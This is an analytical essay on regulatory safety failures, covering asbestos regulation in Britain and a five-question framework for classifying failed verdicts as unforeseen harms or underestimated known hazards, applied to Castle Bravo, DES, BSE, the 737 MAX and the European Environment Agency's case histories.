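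The scarring clearly depended on how much dust people inhaled and for how long. Merewether and Price therefore expected that with less dust the disease would take much longer to disable anyone, and that perfected ventilation would lead to its "almost total disappearance". They thought the improvement would be obvious within about ten years.

Inspectors and manufacturers then worked out the details together, and the Asbestos Industry Regulations of 1931 took effect in March 1932. They required employers to keep dust out of workroom air or, failing that, to supply breathing apparatus. The regulations, together with new arrangements for medical checks and compensation, were the first of their kind in the world. Officials had stopped treating the hazard as unproven and now relied on the claim that the safeguards would work.

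Regulators left out the people who installed asbestos and assumed that the ventilation worked. They and their scientific advisers were reassured by studies that had ended too early to find cancers. In 1969, the regulators considered only asbestosis when they set a dust limit.

### Outside the factory

Merewether had examined only people who handled nearly pure asbestos, so that other dusts would not confuse his results. He estimated that Britain had about 2,200 such workers. Nobody knew how many more people breathed some asbestos at work, and Merewether and Price thought the number would not be "of any particular value". Studying only this group was a sensible way to find out whether asbestos scars the lungs, but a poor way to find out who needed protection, because it left out the men who fitted asbestos around boilers and pipes.

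At a meeting in July 1931, the trade unions asked for compulsory ventilation when workers refitted ships. According to Bartrip, Duncan Wilson, the Deputy Chief Inspector of Factories, rejected this as impractical, and the regulations exempted all work on board ship as well as any job with only occasional exposure. The Royal Navy was spraying asbestos onto the inside of its ships in 1944 and did not stop until 1963.

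Lemen and Bingham, in *A Case Study in Avoiding a Deadly Legacy in Developing Countries*, cite later measurements of the dust from spraying asbestos onto buildings. Researchers counted 70 fibres per millilitre of air ten feet from the nozzle. Britain's limit for factories, introduced in 1969, was 2. The count was still 3 at 25 feet, where a carpenter or an electrician might be doing a different job.

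In the United States, Selikoff (1964) studied 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' experience. Gee and Greenberg report that 339 of them, or 86 percent, had asbestosis, and that lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. More than thirty years after the British inquiry, asbestosis was at least as common among these insulation workers as it had been among the longest-serving British factory workers before regulation. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later called it a "stupid mistake" to have studied factories rather than users.

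### Ventilation that was assumed to work

The committee of inspectors and manufacturers had to decide how dusty a process could be before it needed special measures. Merewether had found the least disease among spinners, so the committee set the limit, which it called the "dust datum", at the level of dust in a well-run spinning room without extractor fans.

Merewether's own conclusion had been stricter. He wrote that factories had to get the dust *below* the level found in spinning to prevent the full disease within a working lifetime. His figures showed that spinners and workers in similar jobs fell ill more slowly, but after about fifteen years their rate of disease approached the rate among people in dustier jobs after five. Nellie Kershaw had worked in a spinning room, although hers may have been dustier than the committee's standard. When the unions asked for the rules to cover spinning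 too, Wilson thought this was unnecessary and certain to provoke the employers.

Inspectors prosecuted only two employers under the rules between 1931 and 1968. This could mean that nearly everybody complied, and Bartrip reports that the inspectors were satisfied with the industry's performance. But in the 1970s, after a Member of Parliament complained that nobody had enforced the rules at an asbestos works in Yorkshire, the Parliamentary Ombudsman investigated and strongly criticised the inspectors. In any case, few people could have known how well the ventilation worked. *Mortality from Lung Cancer and Other Causes among Workers* (Knox, Holmes and colleagues, 1968) describes dust measurements in an asbestos textile factory that go back only to 1951, nearly twenty years after the rules came in, and are not directly comparable because the methods changed so much.

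Bartrip offers one statistic in favour of the controls. Inspectors recorded 18 deaths from asbestosis in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, but Britain was using more than seven times as much asbestos, so deaths had fallen by more than two thirds relative to the size of the industry. However, the people who died in 1957 had mostly inhaled the dust many years earlier, when the industry was much smaller. Dividing their deaths by the tonnage used in 1957 would therefore give an encouraging figure even if the ventilation had achieved nothing.

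As late as 2000, judges at the World Trade Organization considered whether "controlled use" would have been a reasonable alternative to the French ban on asbestos, which Canada had challenged. They found that nobody had shown it worked.

### Studies that stopped too early

Doctors in Britain, Germany and the United States had been reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers since the 1930s. In 1953 Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study deaths among its workers in Rochdale. *Mortality from Lung Cancer in Asbestos Workers* (Doll, 1955) followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in places where they were likely to breathe asbestos. According to the review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, 39 of the men died, 11 of them from lung cancer, compared with 15.4 deaths expected from national rates, 0.8 of them from lung cancer.

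Doll could detect the danger in a study of only 113 men because the risk was so large. If asbestos had merely doubled the risk of lung cancer, he would have expected 1.6 deaths from the disease among them. By the usual formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution), he would have had about a 52 percent chance of finding one death or none, which would have looked normal.

He also concluded that the danger was falling, because he found less lung cancer among men who had worked fewer years in the conditions before 1933. Other researchers wrote in the same year that the cancer might disappear. But lung cancer from asbestos becomes visible 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and in 1955 hardly anyone had worked under the new rules for that long.

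A hypothetical factory shows how misleading this can be. It installs new ventilation at the start of 1933 and hires 50 men each January from then on, all of whom stay. The ventilation reduces the dust, but what remains will still give one man in ten lung cancer. That is five men from each year's intake, and one of them falls ill each year between the twentieth and twenty-fifth anniversaries of their first day. A doctor who counts the cases at the end of a given year will find the following.

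| End of | Men hired since 1933 | Cancers so far | Apparent risk | Cancers still to come in these men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 1952 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 1957 | 1,250 | 15 | 1.2% | 110 |
| 1964 | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% | 110 |

The true risk is 10 percent throughout. The doctor finds nothing for twenty years, and his confidence would grow as the number of healthy men rises to a thousand. After 25 years he still underestimates the risk by a factor of eight. He would do worse in a real factory, because most workers leave. Of the 775 asbestos workers whose length of service Merewether recorded, 17 had stayed for twenty years.

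Suppose that the company improves its ventilation again in 1950. All 15 men with cancer in 1957 started work before 1938, so the managers can blame conditions that no longer exist. Nobody hired under the new conditions can fall ill before 1970. A company that improved its ventilation every fifteen years would never find a cancer from the conditions then in force, however dangerous they were. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna". They trace the reasoning to Murray's remark in 1906 that factories were taking more trouble than before.

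In October 1964 researchers presented a new study of the Rochdale workers at a conference in New York. In the paper, published in 1965, they suggested it was possible that "the specific occupational hazards to life have been completely eliminated". The lead author was J. F. Knox, Turner Brothers' company doctor, who had already investigated cancer deaths in the Rochdale district three times and found no problem. He admitted that he knew nothing about statistics. On a visit to the Canadian mines in 1952, he had also been reassured to hear that many workers over seventy were still active, which was the argument Lucy Deane had answered in 1898.

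### Mesothelioma

Early in 1956, pathologists in Johannesburg examined the body of a mine labourer in his mid-thirties. A large tumour filled the right side of his chest, and both lungs showed signs of asbestosis. The tumour was a mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs so rare that some experts still denied cancers could start there. Around the same time, a chest doctor in Kimberley, near South Africa's asbestos mines, was worried by how many of his patients had these tumours.

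*Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) explains why the link to asbestos was hard to see. The patients included housewives, servants, cattle herders, farmers, an insurance agent and an accountant, and at first none of them appeared to work in an asbestos mine. The doctors saw the pattern only when they asked where each person had lived and worked in the past. The accountant, who died in his mid-thirties, had left the mining district at seven, and his only later contact with asbestos was auditing a mine's books. One farmer had spent a month in a mine as a boy and then two years carting asbestos by donkey wagon, often sleeping on the sacks. Several others had played on the waste dumps as children.

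The paper described 33 cases, 32 of them with a probable history of exposure to asbestos. By the end of June 1960 there were 47 cases, 45 with a possible history of exposure. Wagner and colleagues did not claim to have proved the connection, since they had found physical evidence of asbestos in only eight of the first 33 patients. But pathologists at an institute elsewhere in South Africa had examined 10,000 lungs and found no such tumour. Four of the patients had apparently never been to the mining district, so something else there was unlikely to have caused their tumours. Three of them had insulated boilers or steam pipes, and the fourth had made fireproof clothing.

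Gee and Greenberg describe the news as devastating because a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease, whereas asbestosis and lung cancer usually needed ten years or more. The disease also took longer to appear, about 40 years on average. In London, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) traced the histories of 76 patients. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

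Mesothelioma was therefore an unforeseen harm from a known hazard. A regulator in 1950 who knew that years of heavy dust could damage the lungs still had no reason to think that a child on a waste dump was in danger. The agency dates the end of this ignorance to 1959, which seems about right, although doctors in the 1940s and 1950s had already seen a few cases in people exposed to asbestos. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

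Even so, regulators could have prevented some mesothelioma without knowing about the disease. Gee and Greenberg argue that strict action against asbestosis would also have reduced lung cancer and mesothelioma, because the same dust causes all three diseases. This holds only for people the rules protected, and ventilating a factory would not have protected an insulation worker's family.

### A limit for one disease

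In 1969 Britain replaced its old asbestos rules with new ones that gradually introduced a limit of 2 fibres per millilitre of factory air. The people who set the limit considered only asbestosis, leaving out lung cancer, which Doll had linked to asbestos fourteen years earlier, and mesothelioma, which most experts had accepted as an asbestos disease for five years. The government's own records had contained evidence of a cancer risk since the 1950s. According to Selikoff, the Chief Inspector of Factories reviewed all 365 deaths with asbestosis in his department's files from 1924 to 1955 and found that 65 of them, almost 18 percent, also involved cancer of the lung or its lining.

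The omission mattered because small amounts of dust seem to affect the risk of each disease differently. Merewether thought asbestosis required a minimum amount of dust. If he was right, a limit could in principle prevent it by keeping exposure below that amount. Nobody has found a safe level for the cancers, so a limit that prevented every case of asbestosis might still allow many people to die of cancer. The risk of lung cancer is higher still for exposed people who smoke. In one American study, asbestos alone multiplied that risk by 5 and smoking alone by 10, but the two together multiplied it by more than 50.

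The limit did not even prevent asbestosis. Peto estimated, in evidence to a government inquiry in the 1970s, that one in ten workers exposed at the permitted level would develop the disease. The new rules also still neglected users. Between 1966 and 1973, a medical student who later became a surgeon worked at the Middlesex Hospital in London, where damaged pipe insulation was shedding asbestos into the tunnels between buildings. He died of mesothelioma at 47.

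Doctors with no obvious stake in the industry also thought the danger tolerable. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it would be ludicrous to ban asbestos in all circumstances because it "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". Asbestos did have benefits, for example in fireproofing and brake linings. But *The Lancet* badly underestimated the deaths, and it called the material often irreplaceable without giving much evidence. Some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands later estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, rather than 1993, would have prevented 34,000 of the 52,600 cases expected there between 1969 and 2030.

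### Honest mistakes and suppressed evidence

There is good evidence that the rules of 1931 were an honest misjudgement. Bartrip finds no sign that anyone involved doubted that ventilation would be enough. The strongest evidence is the view of Thomas Legge, who had resigned as a government medical inspector because ministers would not ban lead paint and then advised the trade unions. He had nothing to gain by flattering the manufacturers, and he too expected asbestosis to disappear almost completely. In a book published in 1934, he admitted that opportunities to discover and prevent the disease before the 1920s had been badly missed. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to his critics, Bartrip concedes that with hindsight the rules covered too few processes and people and allowed too much dust.

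The record on cancer is much worse. In 1943 Leroy Gardner, a pathologist at the Saranac Laboratories in the United States, told the companies funding his research that mice exposed to asbestos had developed an excess of lung tumours. The companies forbade him to publish. Turner and Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, showed his findings to its head of research, who thought the link quite plausible because he knew of several cases among employees. When Gardner's successor repeated the experiment and got much the same result, he lost his job, and the laboratory eventually closed. *Protecting the workers*, a study of the statutory Medical Board under the government's 1931 compensation scheme, confirms that the leading firms knew by the 1940s of an unusual rise in lung cancer deaths. Turner's directors later tried to stop Doll from publishing his results, and Selikoff had to use trade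 union records because a manufacturer refused him access to its own.

Concealment of this kind leaves institutions nearly ignorant of a known hazard, because it keeps the evidence from the people who decide. It made the size claim look better than it was and probably delayed action by some years. But companies could not hide everything. Greenberg (1999), in *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers*, notes that German scientists agreed as early as 1943, from published cases, that asbestos caused lung cancer. Germany began compensating workers for it that year. British officials could have read much of the same literature, at least after the war.

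Despite Germany's early decision, industry lobbying helped to double the country's use of asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s and kept asbestos out of the official category for very hazardous substances, according to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*. In Britain, regulators and factory inspectors could look up the cancer risk after Doll published in 1955, but the government took another thirty years to compensate workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

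## How to tell which kind of failure occurred

CFCs caused harm through a mechanism that was unforeseen until about 1974, and asbestos was mostly a known hazard that people underestimated. Both judgements depend on what was known and when, and an investigator can ask the same questions about any other failed verdict. She must first establish which verdict she is judging and its date, because the answers change with the date.

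### Five questions

| Question, as of the date of the verdict | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Had anyone described the harm mechanism? | Unforeseen mechanism | Known hazard |
| 2. Did the assessors know of the description? | Institutional ignorance | They had the chance to use it |
| 3. Was the harm on their list? | They knew of it and left it out | They assessed it in some way |
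| 4. Was the size they gave it about right? | They underestimated the harm or trusted safeguards that did not work | They accepted the harm knowingly |
| 5. Could a test of the day have shown the truth? | The error was hard to avoid | The error was avoidable |

The first four questions locate the error. If all four answers are yes, the certifiers made no mistake about the facts. They knew roughly how much harm to expect and accepted it, so any disagreement with them is about values. The fifth question concerns whether the certifiers could have done better, so it is worth asking whatever the other answers are. A chemist in 1935 had no test that would have connected CFCs with ozone, but the British inspectors of 1930 could have traced the asbestos workers who had already left the trade.

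Only evidence from before the verdict should count, such as a published paper, a memo or meeting minutes. A retired official's memory of what he thought at the time is much weaker evidence. "Unforeseen" can only mean that historians have found no evidence that anyone foresaw the harm, so a forgotten article could change the answer.

### Black swans, epistemic accidents and ignored warnings

Risk analysts already have a classification that resembles the first four questions. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes three types:

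- *Unknown unknowns*, which nobody knows about. These get a no at question 1.
- *Unknown knowns*, which other people know about but the analysts do not. These get a no at question 2.
- Events that the analysts considered but judged so improbable that they did not believe they would occur. These fail at question 4, or at question 3 if the analysts dropped them from the list.

Nassim Taleb, who coined the black swan metaphor, meant an event that surprised everybody completely. *Dragons, black swans and decisions*, by Ale, Hartford and Slater, points out that people have since applied it to events that surprised only some, and to events that were merely unlikely. An investigator should therefore be wary of the phrase. An official who calls a disaster a black swan may mean that nobody could have imagined it, or only that his own committee had thought it improbable.

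Aven's types also leave out an important group of failures, in which a hazard that people had identified and judged highly probable still causes a disaster because the safeguard does not work. The inspectors behind the asbestos rules of 1931, for example, knew that asbestosis was common but believed that ventilation would control it.

The sociologist John Downer is more interested in question 5. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011) he describes *epistemic accidents*, which are caused by false beliefs that engineers had good reason to hold. His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a crack in the aircraft's skin to open a small flap and release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up and a large section came away at once. Downer argues that nobody can test a design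 under every condition it will meet, so engineers have to rely on theories about which conditions matter, and some of those theories will be wrong.

What Downer calls an epistemic accident can involve either kind of failure. CFCs before 1970 would qualify because the mechanism of harm was unforeseen. In the Aloha case, everyone at Boeing knew that aircraft skins crack, and the false belief was about the safeguard. Downer's category is therefore most useful for deciding whether an error was excusable.

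Barry Turner, another sociologist, came to a less forgiving conclusion from the official inquiries he studied for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters typically follow an *incubation period*, in which events that contradict the accepted view of the danger accumulate while people overlook or misread them. One of his cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in October 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Waste had slipped there before, and three years before the disaster a local engineer had written about the danger the waste posed to the school. For disasters of this sort, the answer to question 1 is yes, and the failure shows up at a later question.

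*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Turner. It argues that catastrophes such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not freak accidents, and that people knew about the hazards long beforehand but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. It also argues that designers who had foreseen a dangerous behaviour would probably have redesigned the system to remove it. Both claims can be true only if the people who knew about a hazard often could not remove it. This seems to have happened with Challenger, where some people across NASA's scattered teams and contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail. The answer can therefore be yes to question 1 and no to question 2 even when no one outside the organisation is involved.

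### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. It released 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the forecast at roughly five to six megatons, and Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) puts the highest prediction at six. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands.

The usual explanation is an unforeseen reaction. The lithium in the bomb's fuel was 40 percent the isotope lithium-6, and most of the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a lot of energy. Fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and another neutron that can make more tritium from lithium-6. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert.

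Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and confirm that its knowledge of lithium-7 was poor. The first published observation of tritium from this reaction appeared on the day of the test and put the reaction's cross section, a measure of how likely it is, at about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's, based mostly on measurements that already existed. Bates and Chadwick think physicists should have expected the tritium by 1954, given what they knew about how lithium-7 decays.

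But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, it found that the lithium-7 reactions had added little to the yield. Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original forecast went wrong elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they concede that the real reason may never be fully understood. Outsiders cannot easily check this work because the detailed calculations are in an internal report. Still, the two laboratories agree, and neither has an obvious reason to favor a conclusion that leaves the error unexplained.

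For decades, then, people assumed that a real gap in knowledge had caused a real surprise. Anyone who applied question 1 to the lithium story would have confidently classified Castle Bravo as a case of an unforeseen mechanism.

Castle Bravo is easier to classify if one starts with the harm to the islanders. Fallout harmed them, and everyone involved in the test knew that hydrogen bombs produce fallout. They also knew that the yield forecast could be too low, particularly for the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel. Clearing a larger area would have protected the islanders whatever the reason for the extra yield. Castle Bravo was therefore a case of an underestimated known hazard, even though nobody can yet say with confidence why the estimate was wrong.

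### The pregnancy drug DES

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen, first made in 1938, that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant.

The European Environment Agency describes the effects of DES on the next generation as a complete surprise. On question 1, nobody in the 1940s seems to have suggested that a drug taken during pregnancy could cause cancer in the daughter in her teens or twenties. On question 5, the only direct test would have been to follow the daughters for about two decades. DES caused harm through an unforeseen mechanism, and the long latency would have hidden that harm from any trial of ordinary length.

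Regulators could nevertheless have stopped most of the harm. Data from trials in 1953 showed that DES did not prevent miscarriage in certain groups of women and that it was "positively harmful". According to the agency, people seem not to have appreciated this at the time. Doctors gave up the drug only gradually, companies kept marketing it, and governments banned it only 20 to 30 years later, in response to the cancers.

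A verdict on a medicine weighs harm against benefit. If the medicine has no benefit, even a very small chance of an unknown harm is too much to accept, and a regulator does not need to know what the harm might be. The agency thinks that examining more closely whether DES worked might have prevented some of the daughters' cancers. A certifier who asked only the five questions would miss a lack of benefit, because all five are about harm.

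### Mad cow disease

British officials identified BSE in cattle in 1986. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) reports that the epidemic infected 170,000 cattle and led to the precautionary killing of 4.4 million. It counts 164 deaths in Britain from variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form. The government had reassured the public for years before the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons in March 1996 that the disease had reached humans. Ten cases had been confirmed by then, according to Domeneghetti's *Did mad cow disease cause Brexit*.

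Accounts of what officials believed before 1996 differ sharply. Many of the officials maintain that they were extremely precautionary, but van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, find this unconvincing. Aldy and Viscusi (2013), in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, write that the government and public health officials "failed to identify the risk to humans". If this were literally true, the harm would have been missing from the list and BSE would belong at question 2 or 3.

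The dated record shows that British officials had identified the possible danger of BSE to people but thought it very unlikely. In the 1970s, American officials were worried enough about scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, to keep infected animals out of human and animal food. The European Environment Agency notes that the British agriculture ministry had the same evidence about a possible link between scrapie and human disease, but decided otherwise. In 1988 the Southwood Committee, which advised the government on BSE, thought that a ban on cattle brains in human food might be scientifically justified but considered it politically unrealistic, so it must already have identified the danger. The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000, found that most of those who handled BSE believed it posed no risk to humans and took the science to mean that the likelihood was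 "remote" (EMFs.info quotes the passage).

Officials could have tested at least part of the reasoning behind that number. The favoured theory was that cattle had caught scrapie from sheep, and people had eaten sheep for centuries without obvious harm. But British researchers did not begin testing whether scrapie could pass to cattle until 1996, ten years after BSE appeared. Nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food supply. Slaughterhouses also widely ignored the rules for keeping the most dangerous offal out of meat, and their workers apparently knew this better than the officials who relied on the rules.

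Societal ignorance fairly describes how the cattle disease arose, since there is little sign that anyone had predicted a new epidemic from feeding cattle the remains of other animals. In 1979 an official commission did recommend minimum standards for processing such remains, but a new government dropped the resulting proposals as a burden on industry, and it is unclear whether they would have prevented the outbreak. The human disease is better described as a known hazard that was underestimated.

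### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. False sensor readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new software. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence that it was safe. But the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. For example, the tanker's software compared readings from two sensors, while the MAX's acted on only one.

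People at Boeing had described the danger. A congressional committee revealed in 2019 that a Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing had also listed mistaken activation of the software in its assessment. It rated the consequences in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

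A test available at the time could easily have challenged that assumption. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing tested the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator but left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The MAX is the clearest of the four cases. Its makers underestimated a known hazard even though they had the equipment to test it and one simulator session had come close to showing how serious it was.

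The answer to question 2, however, depends on the assessor. Boeing knew more about the software than the regulator did, so the regulator's failure was partly institutional ignorance.

| | Castle Bravo | DES | BSE in humans | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone described the mechanism? | Fallout from a larger explosion, yes; the cause of the extra yield is still unclear | Apparently not until about 1971 | Yes, as a possibility | Yes, by 2015 at the latest |
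| Did the assessors know? | Yes | No | Yes | Boeing yes, the regulator only in part |
| Was it on the list? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| What size did they give it? | At most 6 megatons (actual: 15) | None | "Remote" | "Major" |
| Could a test have shown the truth? | Probably not the yield, short of an explosion | Only by following daughters for about 20 years | In part, but slowly | Yes, in a simulator |
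| Kind of failure | Underestimated known hazard | Unforeseen mechanism | Underestimated known hazard | Underestimated known hazard |

### What hindsight does to the answers

Investigators who apply the test already know the outcome, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical episodes, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had learned the outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know it. Similarly, a historian finds the engineer's 2015 email because two aircraft crashed, and it now reads like a prediction, though at the time it was a question from one engineer among a great many.

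Hindsight affects questions 1 and 5 most. It makes a vague remark look like a description of the mechanism, and an experiment that nobody had reason to run look like an obvious omission. Requiring dated documents stops people from inventing warnings but not from exaggerating real ones.

To judge whether an inspector was negligent in ignoring a warning, it helps to count the other warnings he received. Suppose he receives 200 in his career, all about equally credible, and five turn out to be right. A historian who studies the five disasters will find an ignored warning in every file and conclude that the inspector was negligent. But when the inspector received each warning, it had only a 2.5 percent chance of being right, and acting on all of them would have meant restricting 195 harmless activities. That might still have been the right policy if the restrictions were minor and the disasters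 terrible. The historian can't tell from the ignored warnings alone whether it was, and would also have to weigh the burden of the restrictions against the harm from the disasters.

Nobody seems to have collected the figures needed for this calculation. In its second volume of case studies, published in 2013, the European Environment Agency looked for *false positives*, hazards that governments regulated as a precaution but that later turned out not to need regulation. It found few, which is useful evidence against the idea that regulators constantly overreact. But this evidence doesn't help much in assessing the inspector's 195 warnings, because officials who rightly ignore a warning leave no regulation to study.

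Hindsight can also make an underestimated hazard look like an unforeseen one. After a disaster, people want a specific cause, and an unknown reaction is more satisfying than a poor approximation somewhere in a calculation. The lithium-7 story probably caught on partly for this reason.

### How finely to describe a mechanism

The preface to the European Environment Agency's first volume groups mesothelioma from asbestos with damage to the ozone layer as cases in which "we were taken by surprise", but its next paragraph dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. That warning was about injured lungs, whereas the surprise was mesothelioma, so both statements are defensible as descriptions of the danger at different levels of detail.

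A serious objection to the distinction between unforeseen harms and underestimated hazards is that the classification depends on how precisely the harm is described. Any harm counts as a known hazard if the description is vague enough, since somebody in 1930 would surely have agreed that a new chemical might do unexpected damage somewhere. Adding enough detail makes any harm an unforeseen mechanism, because nobody predicted exactly which sensor would fail on which flight. An investigator who wants to excuse or blame the certifiers can therefore choose the level of detail that supports that conclusion.

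A practical test would be whether somebody who believed a description of the hazard would have known what precaution to take. "A new chemical might do unexpected damage" fails because it applies equally to every chemical and gives no reason to restrict this one. "The software may act on a false reading from its single sensor" passes because the obvious precaution is to add a second sensor. "The explosion may be much larger than we calculate" also passes, so Castle Bravo can count as a known hazard even while its physics remains in doubt.

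DES is harder to classify. In 1938, the year chemists first made the drug, the French researcher Antoine Lacassagne reported that it caused breast tumours in mice. A doctor who took this seriously might have hesitated to prescribe it to women, but probably out of concern for them rather than their children. By 1961, doctors had learned from the sedative thalidomide that a drug taken in pregnancy could cause severe birth defects. Someone who combined the two findings could have argued for stopping the use of DES, or at least for monitoring the exposed children. The case for calling the children's cancers unforeseen is therefore strong for the 1940s but weaker for the 1960s, much as it is weaker for CFCs in the last few years before 1974.

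Under this rule, mesothelioma caused by the same asbestos factory can be classified in two ways, which is awkward. In a spinner at a Rochdale mill, the disease counts as a further consequence of a known hazard, because he needed less dust in the air and the warnings about lung scarring already gave his employer enough reason to reduce it. In a neighbour of the mill, it counts as harm through an unforeseen mechanism. Protecting her required keeping dust out of the street, and nothing in the rules or medical literature of 1931 gave a clear reason to do that. One might object that a ban would have protected both people, and that the known deaths among workers already justified one. The classification then depends on which precaution the investigator is considering, so the investigator should name it before classifying the failure.

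### The agency's fourteen cases

In 2001, the European Environment Agency drew lessons from fourteen case histories. We can roughly sort these by kind of failure, using the most damaging safety verdict in each case and relying mostly on evidence from the agency's summary chapter.

| Case | Kind of failure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | Known hazard | Officials had identified the costs and benefits of early action before Canada's cod collapsed |
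| Radiation | Known hazard | First reports of injuries in 1896 |
| Benzene | Known hazard | Shown to be a powerful bone marrow poison in 1897 |
| Antibiotics in animal feed | Known hazard | The Swann Committee foresaw many of the problems in the 1960s |
| Sulphur dioxide | Known hazard | Norway accepted the evidence of environmental damage in 1976, Britain only in 1985 |
| MTBE, a petrol additive | Known hazard | Regulators disregarded available information on how it persists in water and spoils the taste |
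| Growth hormones in livestock | Known hazard | Expert committees considered authorised use and paid little attention to misuse |
| BSE | Known hazard, for humans | Officials considered the risk and thought it slight |
| CFCs and related gases | Unforeseen mechanism | No description of the damage to ozone before 1974 |
| DES | Unforeseen mechanism | Cancer in the daughters of treated women was a complete surprise |
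| TBT, used in ship paint | Unforeseen mechanism | Nobody had envisaged that it would build up in top predators |
| Asbestos | Both | Lung damage known from 1898, mesothelioma not until about 1959 |
| PCBs, industrial chemicals | Both | Skin disease in workers known from 1899; their concentration in the far north came as a surprise |
| Pollution of the Great Lakes | Unclear | Researchers started from crashes in bird populations and looked for the cause |

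Known hazards account for eight of the fourteen cases, unforeseen mechanisms for three, and both for two. The Great Lakes case does not fit because the test requires starting with a technology and asking what people knew about it, whereas the researchers there started with dead birds and had many possible chemicals to consider. A reader who described the harms more or less specifically could classify several other cases differently. For example, researchers discovered fairly quickly that TBT lasted longer in water than people had first assumed, and anyone who considered that enough warning would classify TBT as a known hazard.

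The agency was collecting failures, so its cases include hardly any verdicts that turned out well. Nearly every technology has known hazards, and certifiers handle most of them successfully every day. Eight failures would be an excellent record out of many thousands of such judgements but a terrible one out of twenty. The agency's cases don't show which is closer to the truth, so they don't establish that known hazards are nearly three times as dangerous as unforeseen ones, or that most future failures will involve them.

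The proportions of underestimated hazards and unforeseen harms in the collection are not reliable either. The European Environment Agency describes most of the cases in its two volumes as *false negatives*, which it defines as instances where early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. A search for ignored warnings will turn up known hazards. Unforeseen mechanisms are also harder to find, because somebody has to connect the harm with its cause before a historian can write about it. Doctors noticed the harm from DES because it caused a cluster of an extremely rare cancer. If it had slightly increased the rate of a common cancer instead, they might never have noticed, and DES would not be in the collection.

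## How each error escapes a risk calculation and an expert poll

Certifiers of rockets, reactors and other complex systems often support a verdict with a *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts list every accident scenario they can think of, estimate how likely each one is, and add up the results. For a chemical plant with three scenarios, the sum might look like this:

fire (3) + burst tank (5) + toxic leak (2) = 10 accidents per 100,000 years

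If the tank is really ten times as likely to burst, the true total is 55, and the error is an underestimated known hazard. If the plant can also explode in a way that nobody has described, the sum is missing a term for this unforeseen mechanism. An inspector who distrusts the total can recheck the tank and correct the 5. But she could find all three numbers correct with the explosion still missing, and the total could then be too low by any amount.

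### What a safety factor covers

Engineers know that their figures may be wrong, so they add a margin. A bridge with a safety factor of 2, for example, is calculated to carry twice the greatest load expected. Suppose the regulator allows the chemical plant 100 accidents per 100,000 years. The calculated figure of 10 is a tenth of that limit, which leaves enough margin to cover the mistake about the tank. The margin would also cover the explosion if it happened fewer than 90 times in 100,000 years, but nobody has any grounds for thinking so. Engineers can choose a margin for the tank because they know from experience how far off such estimates usually are, but they can't do the same for the explosion because they never estimated how often it would happen.

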